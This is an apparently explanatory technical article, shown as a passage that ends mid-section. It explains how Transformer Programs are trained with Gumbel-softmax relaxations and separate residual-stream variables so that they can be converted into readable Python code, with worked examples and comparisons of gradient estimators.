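# Training transformers that convert into discrete programs: how gradient descent chooses variables, attention rules and lookup tables

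## What a decompilable transformer is and why gradient descent cannot train it directly

A Transformer Program is a transformer neural network constrained so that, after training, a fixed procedure can convert its weights into ordinary computer code. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) introduced the design in *Learning Transformer Programs* and trained it on small tasks, such as reversing or sorting a string, and on two language tasks, finding names in news text and classifying texts. The resulting Python code computes the same function as the network, and a person can step through it with a standard debugger. Training is difficult because a program consists of all-or-nothing choices, while gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, makes small adjustments to continuous numbers.

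### Transformers and the residual stream

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, and single letters or digits in most of the tasks discussed here. The network keeps a vector for each position in the sequence. This vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, and a linear classifier turns each final vector into a set of scores, one for each possible answer.

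Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. For each position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the keys at all positions. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the average of the values under those weights. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies from, and the values are what it copies. The second part, a feed-forward network or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the information at each position separately.

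Each part adds its output to the vector at a position instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, which every component reads through a linear projection and writes to by addition. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes it as the sum of the input embeddings and the outputs of all components so far.

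Signals that have been added together are hard to separate. Suppose one head adds the vector (1, 0) when the previous letter is a vowel, and another adds (0.6, 0.8) when the current letter has occurred before. A later component that reads the first coordinate gets 1 after a vowel, 0.6 for a repeated letter and 1.6 for both. Someone who knew the two directions could still work out the two signals from both coordinates. If a third signal is added to the same two coordinates, this no longer works, because different combinations of strengths give the same sum.

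Nothing in an ordinary transformer prevents this crowding, and the model's proportions encourage it. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The stream's coordinates also have no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies how networks pack features into shared directions, which is called superposition, and connects it with neurons that respond to several features. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the Transformer Program design, describes this entanglement as the main obstacle to getting symbolic programs out of a standard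 transformer.

### RASP and Tracr: from programs to weights

One could also begin from the program. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, defined a small programming language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 at every position, stand for the MLP. A pair of operations called `select` and `aggregate` stands for an attention head. Three lines reverse a string:

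```
opp     = length - indices - 1
flip    = select(indices, opp, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "abbc", `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3 and `length` is 4, so `opp`, which gives the opposite position for each position, is 3, 2, 1, 0. `select` takes `indices` as keys and `opp` as queries, tests every pair for equality and returns a table of 0s and 1s. For each row of the table, `aggregate` averages the tokens at the positions marked with a 1. When a row marks only one position, as here, `aggregate` copies that token.

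| Position | Query (`opp`) | Key 0 (a) | Key 1 (b) | Key 2 (b) | Key 3 (c) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | c |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | b |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | b |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a |

Even computing `length` requires an attention step. The program marks position 0 with a 1 and all others with a 0, averages over the whole string to get 1/4 for a four-letter string, and inverts the result to get 4. Reversal therefore takes two layers with one head each, the first to find the length and the second to move the letters. RASP has the limits of a transformer built in. No loop can run for a number of rounds that depends on the input, and each entry in a `select` table depends on only one pair of positions.

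Weiss and colleagues also trained a real transformer to imitate one of their programs, which counts, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. The transformer reached 99.9% test accuracy, and its attention patterns resembled the program's. But the training signal included the desired attention patterns as well as the correct answers, so someone had to know the program beforehand.

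*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a RASP program directly into transformer weights, without training. The compiler represents the program as a graph, works out which values each variable can take, translates each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, and assigns these pieces to layers. Each variable gets its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream, which no other variable uses at any layer. An MLP works as a lookup table when its inputs and outputs are both categorical, meaning they take values from a finite list of names. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with twelve dimensions for the input embeddings, one for whether the current token is an "x", and one for the answer.

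Such a network is easy to read but wastes space. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to learn a projection that compressed compiled models into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped features the task did not need and stored less important ones in superposition. Variables that a compiler has separated can therefore become mixed again when an optimizer compresses the model, which is a reason to build the separation into the architecture.

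### Training first, converting afterwards

RASP and Tracr both need a human to write the program. Friedman and colleagues instead used gradient descent to train a network on examples of inputs and correct outputs, then converted the network into code. They saw no clear way to map an arbitrary transformer to a RASP program, so they restricted the transformer to configurations for which a map exists. They kept Tracr's rule that each variable has its own block of the residual stream, and also required each component to apply a rule simple enough to write out in full. Their method trains a smooth approximation of the restricted model, rounds it to a discrete one, and prints the discrete one as Python.

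It has since become possible to convert some ordinary transformers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate small trained GPT-2-style models into a dialect of RASP. Their exact translation grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they prune it and accept the result if it agrees with the original model on at least 90% of inputs. This often yields short programs for models that also handle inputs longer than those in their training data, but it does not succeed on models that fail at longer inputs. The architecture of a Transformer Program guarantees that the conversion always works and matches the model exactly, but not that the resulting program performs its task well.

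*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) separates three requirements. The architecture must be able to express a correct program, training must find one and keep it while the choices become discrete, and someone must be able to check that it is correct. A hand-written solution shows that the architecture can express a correct program for a given range of inputs, but not that training will find or keep one.

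### What has to be chosen

Training must search over the following choices, where *m* is the number of variables in the residual stream, *k* is the number of values a variable can take (its cardinality) and *N* is the number of positions in the sequence.

| Choice | Options | When it is made |
|---|---|---|
| Which variable a component reads | One of *m*; an attention head chooses three times, for query, key and value | Once, in training |
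| Which key value each query value matches | One of *k*, for each of the *k* query values | Once, in training |
| Which position wins when a head copies a value | One of *N* | Afresh for every input |
| What a lookup table returns | One of *k*, for each combination of input values (*k*² combinations for two categorical inputs) | Once, in training |

Even a tiny model can represent too many programs to try one by one. The simplest model that Friedman and colleagues trained has two layers with one head each, no lookup tables, and variables with ten values. Its first head can read two variables, tokens and positions, so it has 2³ = 8 ways to choose its query, key and value. It matches each of the ten query values to one of ten key values, which allows 10¹⁰ matching rules. The second head can also read the first head's output, so it has 3³ = 27 ways to choose its inputs, and it also has 10¹⁰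 possible matching rules. That makes about 2 × 10²² programs, though many behave identically. The best models for sorting and reversal are much larger, with three layers of eight heads. The search therefore needs a signal that shows which changes would improve the program.

### Why an argmax gives no such signal

Gradient descent measures the error of a network's output as a number, the loss. It uses derivatives to compute how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The obvious way to store a choice in a network is to score each option and take the one with the highest score, but this operation, called argmax, doesn't give gradient descent a useful derivative.

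For example, a component might choose the higher-scoring of two variables: A, which holds 0 and has a score of 1.0, and B, which holds 1 and has a score of 0.4. If the correct output is 1, the component picks A, outputs 0, and has a squared error of 1. Raising B's score to 0.41 changes neither the choice nor the error. The derivative is zero, so gradient descent leaves both scores unchanged, however many steps it takes. The error drops to 0 in a single jump when B's score passes 1.0, and the derivative is undefined at the tie.

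*Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) works through a two-option case of this kind, called "Single Coinflip", and concludes that the zero derivative rules out learning by gradients. The same problem occurs with more options. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) both state that the derivative of an argmax is zero everywhere except at ties, where it does not exist.

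The remedy is a relaxation, which replaces the choice between A and B with a weighted mixture of the two. The weights are a softmax of the scores, so the output changes smoothly as the scores change. In the example, B gets the weight 1 / (1 + e^(1.0 − 0.4)) ≈ 0.354, so the output is 0.354 and the squared error is about 0.417. The derivative of the error with respect to B's score is now about −0.295, so a gradient step raises that score. After enough steps B has the higher score, and picking the top-scoring option gives the right answer.

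Mixing options works only if the rest of the network can compute with a mixture. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* gives the counterexample of choosing a string of code to send to a compiler, which can't compile a mixture of 35% of one program and 65% of another. In a Transformer Program, each variable is a one-hot vector, with a single 1 marking its value and 0s elsewhere, so a mixture of two values is still a vector that later layers can multiply and add. This is why training uses a network that can be converted into code afterwards, rather than the code itself.

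*SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) says that a good stand-in for a hard operation must be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, avoid long flat stretches, and turn back into the original operation as a softness parameter, here called the temperature, goes to zero. In one of the paper's examples, the hard version picks the largest of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 and returns 0.8. The soft version gives the three numbers weights of about 0.004, 0.042 and 0.953 and returns their weighted sum, 0.78. Lowering the temperature brings the two results closer together but makes the gradients less informative.

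The softmax gives every option some positive weight at any temperature above zero, so it never selects exactly one. The soft model that gradient descent trains is therefore a different function from the hard model that becomes code, and the two may give different answers. Friedman and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax, a variant that adds random noise to the scores, and lower its temperature during training.

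### The classifier stays continuous

The final linear classifier needs no relaxation because its weights stay real-valued even after the model is converted into a program. For each possible answer, it adds up one contribution from every variable, and the model outputs the answer with the largest total. A slide by Friedman and colleagues labels this classifier "Continuous feature classifier" and the rest of the model "Discrete feature extractor". They report that a learned sorting program is about 300 lines of Python, not counting the classifier weights.

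These weights can decide the answer. Lee and colleagues traced an error in a program meant to list the distinct values in a sequence from most to least frequent. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. At the second output position, an attention head had correctly counted four 4s. Without that count, the classifier's score was slightly higher for the right answer, 3, than for 4 (15.894 against 15.797). The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, which left 4 ahead by 14.353 to 7.310. The counting rule in the Python code was correct, so a reader who checked only that rule would have missed the error.

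## Sampling discrete choices with Gumbel-softmax

A softmax mixture of two variables gives gradient descent a usable gradient, but a component that reads the mixture is never trained on either variable alone. The Gumbel-softmax comes closer to a discrete choice by picking options at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores, and then smoothing each pick. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) named the method in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Maddison, Mnih and Teh published the same distribution that month in *The Concrete Distribution*.

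### Why choose at random

In the earlier example, variable A had the higher score but variable B held the correct output. Suppose the component picks B with its softmax probability, 0.354, and A otherwise. A single pick still has a squared error of 1 or 0, but the average error over many picks is 0.646, and it falls smoothly as B's score rises. Its derivative with respect to that score is −0.354 × 0.646, or about −0.229, so gradient descent can reduce the average error.

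Minimizing the average error does not rule out the best solution. The average can't be lower than the best option's error, and it equals that error when the best option has all the probability.

The average takes too much computation to calculate exactly. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, note that the exact gradient for a choice among *n* options takes *n* evaluations of the loss. This is manageable for two options, but a Transformer Program makes many choices at once, and even the smallest one described above has about 2 × 10²² combinations. Training therefore has to estimate the gradient from a few random samples, which requires a way to differentiate through sampling.

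### Drawing an exact sample

The first ingredient, the Gumbel-max trick, is older than either paper. It turns a random choice into an addition followed by an argmax:

1. For each option, draw a number *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the noise *g* = −log(−log *u*), which follows a Gumbel distribution.
2. Add the noise to the option's score (also called its logit).
3. Pick the option with the largest sum.

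If the scores are *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, option *i* wins with probability e^(*a*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*a*ⱼ), which is its softmax probability. This follows from the formula for the noise, in which −log *u* behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1. Picking the largest sum of score and noise is the same as dividing each option *i*'s waiting time by e^(*a*ᵢ) and picking the shortest. After the division, option *i* behaves like an event that happens at the rate e^(*a*ᵢ). When several independent events of this kind can happen, the probability that a given one happens first is its share of the total rate, which is the softmax probability.

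Here is one draw among three options:

| Option | Score | Softmax probability | *u* | Noise *g* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.507 | 0.441 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.717 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.186 | 0.259 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Option 2 wins this draw, although option 1 has the highest score. With fresh noise each time, option 1 would win about 51% of draws, option 2 about 31% and option 3 about 19%.

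This helps training because the noise comes from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the scores. The scores are added to the noise, and addition is differentiable, so only the final argmax still blocks the gradient.

### Smoothing the sample

The second ingredient replaces that argmax with a softmax at temperature τ. Instead of a one-hot vector, the result is a vector of weights:

```
y_i = exp((a_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((a_j + g_j) / τ)
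```

These weights have a simple derivative with respect to the scores:

```
∂y_i / ∂a_j = y_i (δ_ij − y_j) / τ
```

Here δ_ij is 1 if *i* and *j* are the same option and 0 otherwise. Raising an option's score thus raises its own weight and lowers all the others. For the draw above, the temperature has a large effect on both the weights and the slope:

| τ | Weight of option 1 | Weight of option 2 | Weight of option 3 | Slope of option 2's weight in its own score |
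|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.248 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.177 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

At temperature τ = 3, the sample blends all three options. At τ = 0.01, it is nearly one-hot and its gradient is nearly zero.

The temperature never changes which option has the largest sum, because dividing every sum by the same positive number preserves their order. *The Concrete Distribution* states that, at any temperature, rounding a soft sample therefore gives an exact draw from the softmax probabilities. Lowering the temperature brings each sample closer to a definite choice, but it doesn't make the choice less random. Even at τ = 0.01, option 1 would win only 51% of draws, whereas a program extracted from these scores would always use option 1. The draws become predictable only if training pushes the scores apart.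 If nine of ten options have equal scores, the tenth must score about 6.8 higher to win 99% of draws.

### The training objective

Friedman and colleagues apply this method to the program's weights. Each read gate is a one-hot vector that selects the variable a component reads, and it has a score for every available variable. A head's predicate matrix is a table that assigns each query value the key value it matches, and each row has a score for every key value. With *m* variables of cardinality *k*, an attention head that copies values has 3*m* scores for its three gates and *k*² for its predicate matrix. The two-head model has 2 × 10²² possible programs, but 215 scores, 106 for the first head and 109 for the second, are enough to give each one a probability.

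Writing Φ for all the scores and θ for the weights of one program, training minimizes the expected loss over programs:

```
L(Φ) = E_θ [ E_(w,y) [ −log p(y | w; θ) ] ]
     ≈ (1/S) Σ_s E_(w,y) [ −log p(y | w; θ_s) ]
```

The inner average runs over examples, each with an input *w* and a correct answer *y*. The penalty −log *p* is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The outer average runs over programs drawn from the distribution that Φ defines. The second line estimates this outer average from *S* samples, each a complete set of soft weights. After training, Friedman and colleagues keep the most probable option for every choice.

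The choices are independent under this distribution, so it can't divide its probability between two good programs without also producing hybrids of them. Suppose a task needs two gates to read the same variable, either A or B. If each gate picks A or B with equal probability, half the samples are mismatched, and training has to make both gates favor the same variable.

Friedman and colleagues take one sample per step, so *S* = 1. In their formula the sampled weights sit outside the average over examples, which means that one sampled program handles the whole batch of 512. If the noise makes a head read positions instead of tokens, it does so for all 512 examples. The variance of the gradient then splits into two parts:

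```
variance = V_program + V_examples / B
```

*V*_program is the variance between sampled programs, *V*_examples is the variance between examples under a fixed program, and *B* is the batch size. A larger batch reduces only the contribution from examples. Reducing the contribution from sampled programs requires either sampling more programs per step, which increases computation proportionally, or averaging over successive steps. The optimizer, Adam, does some of this averaging by keeping a running average of recent gradients.

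A larger batch does average out the noise in the choice of position, because a head makes that choice separately for each input. Friedman and colleagues relax the choice in each row of the attention pattern, so each input has its own random draws.

### Bias at high temperature, variance at low temperature

A gradient estimate is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true gradient, and it has high variance if individual samples scatter widely around that average. Changing the temperature of the Gumbel-softmax reduces either bias or variance but increases the other.

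The simplest case has two options, A and B, with equal scores. The loss is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the relaxed loss is the weight on A. The true derivative of the expected loss with respect to A's score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The relaxed estimates can be worked out from the formulas above:

| τ | Average estimate (true value 0.25) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.077 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.075 |
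| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 2.0 |

At τ = 3, nearly all samples give about the same slope, which is less than a third of the true one. At τ = 0.01, the average slope is right, but many samples give slopes close to zero and a few give very large ones. When the noise produces a near-tie, the slope can reach 1/(4τ), which is 25 at τ = 0.01.

A second source of bias appears when the loss is curved, because the loss of a mixture then differs from the average loss of the choices in it. In the squared-error example, the mixture gave a slope of −0.295, while the true slope for a random choice is −0.229. *The Concrete Distribution* notes that the gradients are unbiased for the relaxed model but biased for the discrete one.

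These errors can build up when one soft choice feeds into another. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) applies the Gumbel-softmax to simulations that run for many steps. At τ = 1 the gradient estimates vary little, but their average moves further from the true gradient as the number of steps grows. A Transformer Program has only two or three layers, but its later layers also take soft outputs as inputs, so some error probably builds up there too.

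At high temperatures, later layers may also learn to rely on the exact proportions of a blend, which rounding destroys. A variable with eight values can hold at most three bits once it is discrete, but a soft version is a list of real numbers and can hold far more. Maddison, Mnih and Teh prove that at temperatures of 1/(*n* − 1) or below, where *n* is the number of options, the distribution has no peak in its interior, so samples can't cluster around a particular blend. For eight options the limit is about 0.14. They call this guideline conservative, and their own best temperature for eight options was 2/3.

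### Two alternatives: straight-through and score-function estimators

The straight-through estimator avoids blends in the forward pass by making a hard choice when it computes the output and the loss, but it computes the gradient as if the choice had been soft. In the three-option draw, later layers would receive (0, 1, 0), while the backward pass at τ = 1 would use the slope 0.248. This version, with Gumbel noise, is the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. An older version omits the noise and takes its slopes from the plain softmax of the scores. PyTorch's `torch.nn.functional.gumbel_softmax` returns one-hot samples with soft gradients if the user sets `hard=True`. Friedman and colleagues train with soft samples in both the forward and backward passes.

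Hard outputs match the final program better, but the gradient then comes from a different computation than the loss. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, proves that this mismatch biases the gradient by an amount that depends on the distance between the hard and soft samples, and that the bias persists even when the scores strongly favour one option. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) describes the older, noise-free version more favourably, as an unbiased estimator of a first-order approximation to the true gradient. This approximation predicts the loss at the other options by extending the slope at the chosen option in a straight line.

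In the squared-error example, switching from A to B changes the error by −1. The slope is −2 at A and 0 at B, so the straight line predicts twice the real change when A is drawn and no change when B is drawn. Weighted by how often each is drawn, the estimate averages −0.295 instead of the true −0.229. ReinMax, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023, corrects this by averaging the slopes at A and B. Here the average is −1, the exact change.

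ReinMax is more accurate than the straight-through estimator, but its gradients are noisier. On a small image model at τ = 1.3, Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax gradients and 2.7 for straight-through ones. They reduce the noise with Gumbel-Rao, which keeps the hard choice fixed and averages the soft slope over several noise draws that would all have led to that choice. The network runs only once, though the extra sampling makes the estimator about three times slower. Their two new variants trained image models better than plain ReinMax. Since Transformer Programs use one sample per step, this kind of averaging is an obvious method to try on them, but it would require hard choices in the forward pass.

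The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, needs no soft version of anything. It samples a hard choice *z*, observes the loss *f*(*z*) and relies on this identity:

```
∇ E[ f(z) ] = E[ f(z) ∇ log p(z) ]
```

Choices that led to a high loss become less probable relative to the rest. The estimate is unbiased and works even if the loss has no derivative with respect to *z*, for example when *z* is code that a compiler must run.

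Its weakness is high variance. In the case with two equal scores, it returns 0.5 after a draw of A and 0 after a draw of B, which correctly average to 0.25. Adding 10 to both losses doesn't change which option is better, but the two estimates become 5.5 and −5. Subtracting a typical loss, or baseline, removes most of this noise. A harder problem remains, because the same single number is used to assign credit to every choice at once. The two-head model makes 26 choices per sampled program (three gates and ten rows for each head), and it is impossible to tell from the loss alone which of them helped. A relaxed gradient provides a separate slope for each option.

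Jang and colleagues compared the estimators on two tasks with images of handwritten digits: predicting the lower half of a digit from the upper half, and compressing a digit into hidden variables and reconstructing it. Each hidden layer held 20 categorical variables with ten values each. They trained the Gumbel-softmax models with soft samples but tested them with hard ones. Lower numbers are better:

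| Estimator | Predicting half a digit | Compression and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Score function | 73.1 | 110.6 |
| Straight-through, without noise | 61.8 | 110.9 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 59.7 | 107.8 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 59.0 | 101.5 |

A score-function method can overtake the relaxation when given more samples. On half-digit prediction with a two-layer binary model, *The Concrete Distribution* reports 58.5 for the relaxation and 61.4 for a score-function method when each uses one sample per example (lower is better). With 50 samples, the relaxation scores 53.4 and the score-function method 51.8. The relaxation's advantage is therefore greatest when samples are scarce, as in the setup Friedman and colleagues chose.

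### What the noise adds

An alternative is to leave out the noise and anneal a plain softmax. The closest test of this comes from logic gate networks, in which each neuron is trained to become one of 16 logic gates, such as AND or OR. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard training method, a plain softmax over the 16 gates, with a straight-through Gumbel-softmax. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the Gumbel-softmax networks trained up to 4.5 times faster and lost much less accuracy when the gates became discrete. Removing the straight-through step while keeping the noise made training slightly faster but increased the accuracy loss.

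One explanation for the benefit of noise is that it smooths the loss. Averaging the loss over Gumbel noise adds a penalty of roughly π²/(12τ²) times the total curvature of the loss, which steers training towards flat regions where rounding the scores does little harm. This formula is an approximation for high temperatures. As τ falls, its error term grows as 1/τ³, faster than the penalty, so the formula is unreliable at τ = 0.1. The support at low temperatures comes from experiments in which Yousefi and colleagues estimated the curvature of trained networks and found that it shrank as the temperature fell.

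### The temperature schedule and other settings

For the algorithmic tasks, Friedman and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimizer | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.05 |
| Batch size | 512 |
| Training examples | 16,000 |
| Epochs (passes through the training data) | 250 |
| Samples per step | 1 |
| Temperature | 3.0 to 0.01, lowered geometrically at every step |

The learning rate, about 0.05, is high compared with the 0.0003 used for the ordinary transformers in the same experiments. Adam rescales each gradient by its recent size, so a score whose gradients keep the same sign moves by about that much per step and can rise by 1 in 20 steps. Training takes nearly 8,000 steps in all, at about 31 per epoch.

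A geometric schedule multiplies the temperature by the same factor each time. After *t* epochs it is

```
τ(t) = 3.0 × (0.01 / 3.0)^(t / 250)
```

The temperature falls by about 2.3% per epoch and halves roughly every 30 epochs:

| Epoch | 0 | 48 | 79 | 125 | 149 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The model thus trains for 48 epochs at temperatures above 1, about 100 between 1 and 0.1, and another 100 below 0.1. Below 0.1, most draws give the discrete choices almost no gradient and a few give them a very large one. The continuous final classifier still receives ordinary gradients and can keep adapting to whatever the discrete part computes.

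Earlier users of the method kept the temperature much higher. Jang and colleagues never went below 0.5 in their compression experiments and kept τ at 1 for half-digit prediction. Maddison, Mnih and Teh used fixed temperatures and found no need for annealing. Yousefi and colleagues, who trained logic gate networks at fixed temperatures, found that training was markedly slower above 1 and below 0.1, although final accuracy varied little except at 2 and 0.01. Transformer Programs spend about 40% of their training between 0.1 and 1. The comparison is loose because logic gate networks have a different structure and a schedule passes through each temperature only briefly.

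The temperature has to get close to zero because the forward pass uses soft samples, which are nearly one-hot, like the vectors in the extracted code, only at very low temperatures. But training at these temperatures can reduce accuracy, as Lee and colleagues found late in training. Later variants of the method change the temperature schedule or replace softmax with sparsemax, a related function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero.

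## Separate variables in the residual stream and learning which ones to read

A Transformer Program gives each variable its own block of coordinates in the residual stream. The architecture fixes which block each component writes to before training starts, and training determines which blocks it reads.

### One block for each variable

At each position, the stream starts with two categorical variables, the token and its position in the sequence. Both are one-hot vectors of length *k*, and on the algorithmic tasks they don't change during training. All categorical variables have the same length so that any component can read any of them. Friedman and colleagues set *k* to the maximum sequence length, which is 16 for the two bracket-matching tasks and 8 for the other algorithmic tasks in their main comparison.

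Each attention head appends its output to the stream as a new block of *k* coordinates. For a layer *i* with a single head *h*, the update is

```
x_i = [ x_(i−1) ; h(x_(i−1)) ]
```

Appending a head's output to the residual stream is equivalent to padding the output with zeros and adding it to the stream. An ordinary transformer also adds each head's output to the stream, but here each head adds to coordinates that every other component leaves at zero. A model with *L* layers of *H* heads and no other components therefore ends with a stream of width (2 + *L* × *H*)*k*.

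The two-layer, one-head model has *k* = 10, so its final width is 40. Its task is a small test of in-context learning. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the model must output the number that followed that letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For the input "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. A start marker occupies position 0, so the final "a" is at position 7, where the trained model's stream holds these values:

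| Coordinates | Variable | Value at position 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Token | a |
| 11–20 | Position | 7 |
| 21–30 | Output of the first head | 2 |
| 31–40 | Output of the second head | 1 |

The first head copied the token from the previous position. The second head attended to position 2, where the first head had written "a", and copied the token there, which is the answer. The learned program made no errors on held-out test data.

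Because nothing is overwritten, the stream grows with every component. Each categorical head or lookup table appends a categorical variable, and each numerical head appends a number. The best sorting model has three layers, each with four categorical heads, four numerical heads and four lookup tables. By the end, its stream holds 26 categorical variables and 13 numbers, which take up 221 coordinates. The ordinary transformers in the same experiments used 256, so at this scale keeping the variables separate requires no extra width.

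*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes the blocks of the residual stream as coordinate-aligned orthogonal subspaces, so every coordinate has a fixed meaning. Unlike an ordinary transformer's stream, this one can't be rotated freely, because components must read whole blocks.

Later designs have kept this scheme. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changes the relaxation and the attention rules but keeps the blocks and the way components read them. Zhang and colleagues store each variable as a single number instead of a one-hot block, but their components still learn which variables to read and still append their outputs.

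### Fixed addresses, learned contents

In the small model, the first head writes to coordinates 21–30 whatever its weights are. A head in a Transformer Program has no gate for choosing where to write, and it lacks the trained output matrix that lets an ordinary attention head write its result in any direction in the residual stream.

Training determines which variable the head copies, through its value gate, and which position it copies from, through its matching rule. If the value gate selects tokens, the head writes a token to its new block. To make the code readable, the conversion to Python follows the chain of value gates back to the input, so that a head's output appears as "a" or "b" instead of an integer.

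Fixing the addresses does not reduce what the model can compute. If two heads of the same kind in one layer swapped addresses, swapping the corresponding weights in the later gates and the classifier would keep the model's answers the same. Learning the addresses would only add duplicate programs and the risk that two heads write to the same block.

The choice of which variables each component reads alone determines how the components connect. A head's output affects the answer if a later component reads it or if the final classifier, which takes every block as input, gives it weight. Heads in the same layer can't read each other's outputs, so a calculation in which each head needs the previous head's result takes one layer per head.

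### How a read gate works

A head has three one-hot read gates, π_Q, π_K and π_V, for its query, key and value. For *m* variables, a gate π has *m* entries and defines a projection matrix with *mk* rows and *k* columns:

```
W = [ π_1 I ; π_2 I ; … ; π_m I ]ᵀ
```

Here I is the *k*-by-*k* identity matrix, which copies a block unchanged. Multiplying the stream by W multiplies each block by its gate entry and adds up the results:

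```
x W = π_1 x_1 + π_2 x_2 + … + π_m x_m
```

If π = (1, 0), the head receives the token block exactly, and if π = (0, 1), it receives the position block. The gate is part of the program's weights, so the head reads the same variable at every position of every input.

In the small model's trained program, the gates are set as follows:

| Head | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Position | Position | Token |
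| Second | Token | Output of the first head | Token |

Each of the second head's projection matrices has 30 × 10 = 300 entries, but only three trainable parameters determine them. These are the gate's scores (φ_Q, φ_K or φ_V), which the Gumbel-softmax turns into a soft gate during training.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a gate score shows what makes training favour one variable over another. Let *r* be the mixture that the head receives and *d* the derivative of the loss with respect to *r*. Combining the formula for *r* with the softmax derivative gives

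```
∂L/∂φ_i = (π_i / τ) Σ d · (x_i − r)
```

The sum runs over the positions and examples in the batch. Gradient descent raises a variable's score if moving the mixture towards that variable would lower the loss, so a head's output gains score only once it holds something useful. In the small model, training does not favour the first head's output as the second head's key until the first head has begun to copy previous tokens, and copying them brings little benefit until the second head reads the result. Because of the factor π_i, a variable with almost no weight in the current sample also gets almost no gradient. Noise can restore its weight, but this happens less often as its score falls further behind.

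### What a head receives at high temperature

Suppose that *k* is 4, that the letters a, b, c and d are stored as values 0 to 3, and that positions also run from 0 to 3. A gate chooses between token and position, and after the noise the token's total is 0.6 higher. At temperature τ = 3, the gate is about (0.55, 0.45). The head then receives these vectors:

| Input | Token block | Position block | What the head receives |
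|---|---|---|---|
| b at position 3 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.55, 0, 0.45) |
| d at position 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.45, 0, 0.55) |
| b at position 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

No line of the extracted code could produce the first two vectors, since a program reads either the token or the position. Separate blocks in the stream were meant to keep the variables apart, but the gate adds the blocks together on the same *k* coordinates, so the second coordinate means both "letter b" and "position 1". As a result, the first two inputs give nearly the same vector although they share neither letter nor position. The third vector looks like a reading of one variable, but that variable can't be identified from the vector alone.

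Blending also affects matching. If the query and key gates both give the token a weight of 0.55 and the position a weight of 0.45, the head's score for a pair of positions combines four comparisons: token with token (weight 0.30), token with position (0.25), position with token (0.25) and position with position (0.20). The head uses the same predicate matrix for all four, so the row for value 1 is trained on both the letter b and position 1. The head's output is then also a blend, and heads in the next layer mix it with other variables.

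With the same scores and noise, the token's weight rises to 0.65 at τ = 1 and to 0.998 at τ = 0.1. Lee and colleagues point out that this sharpening changes the information later components receive.

### How the number of choices grows with depth

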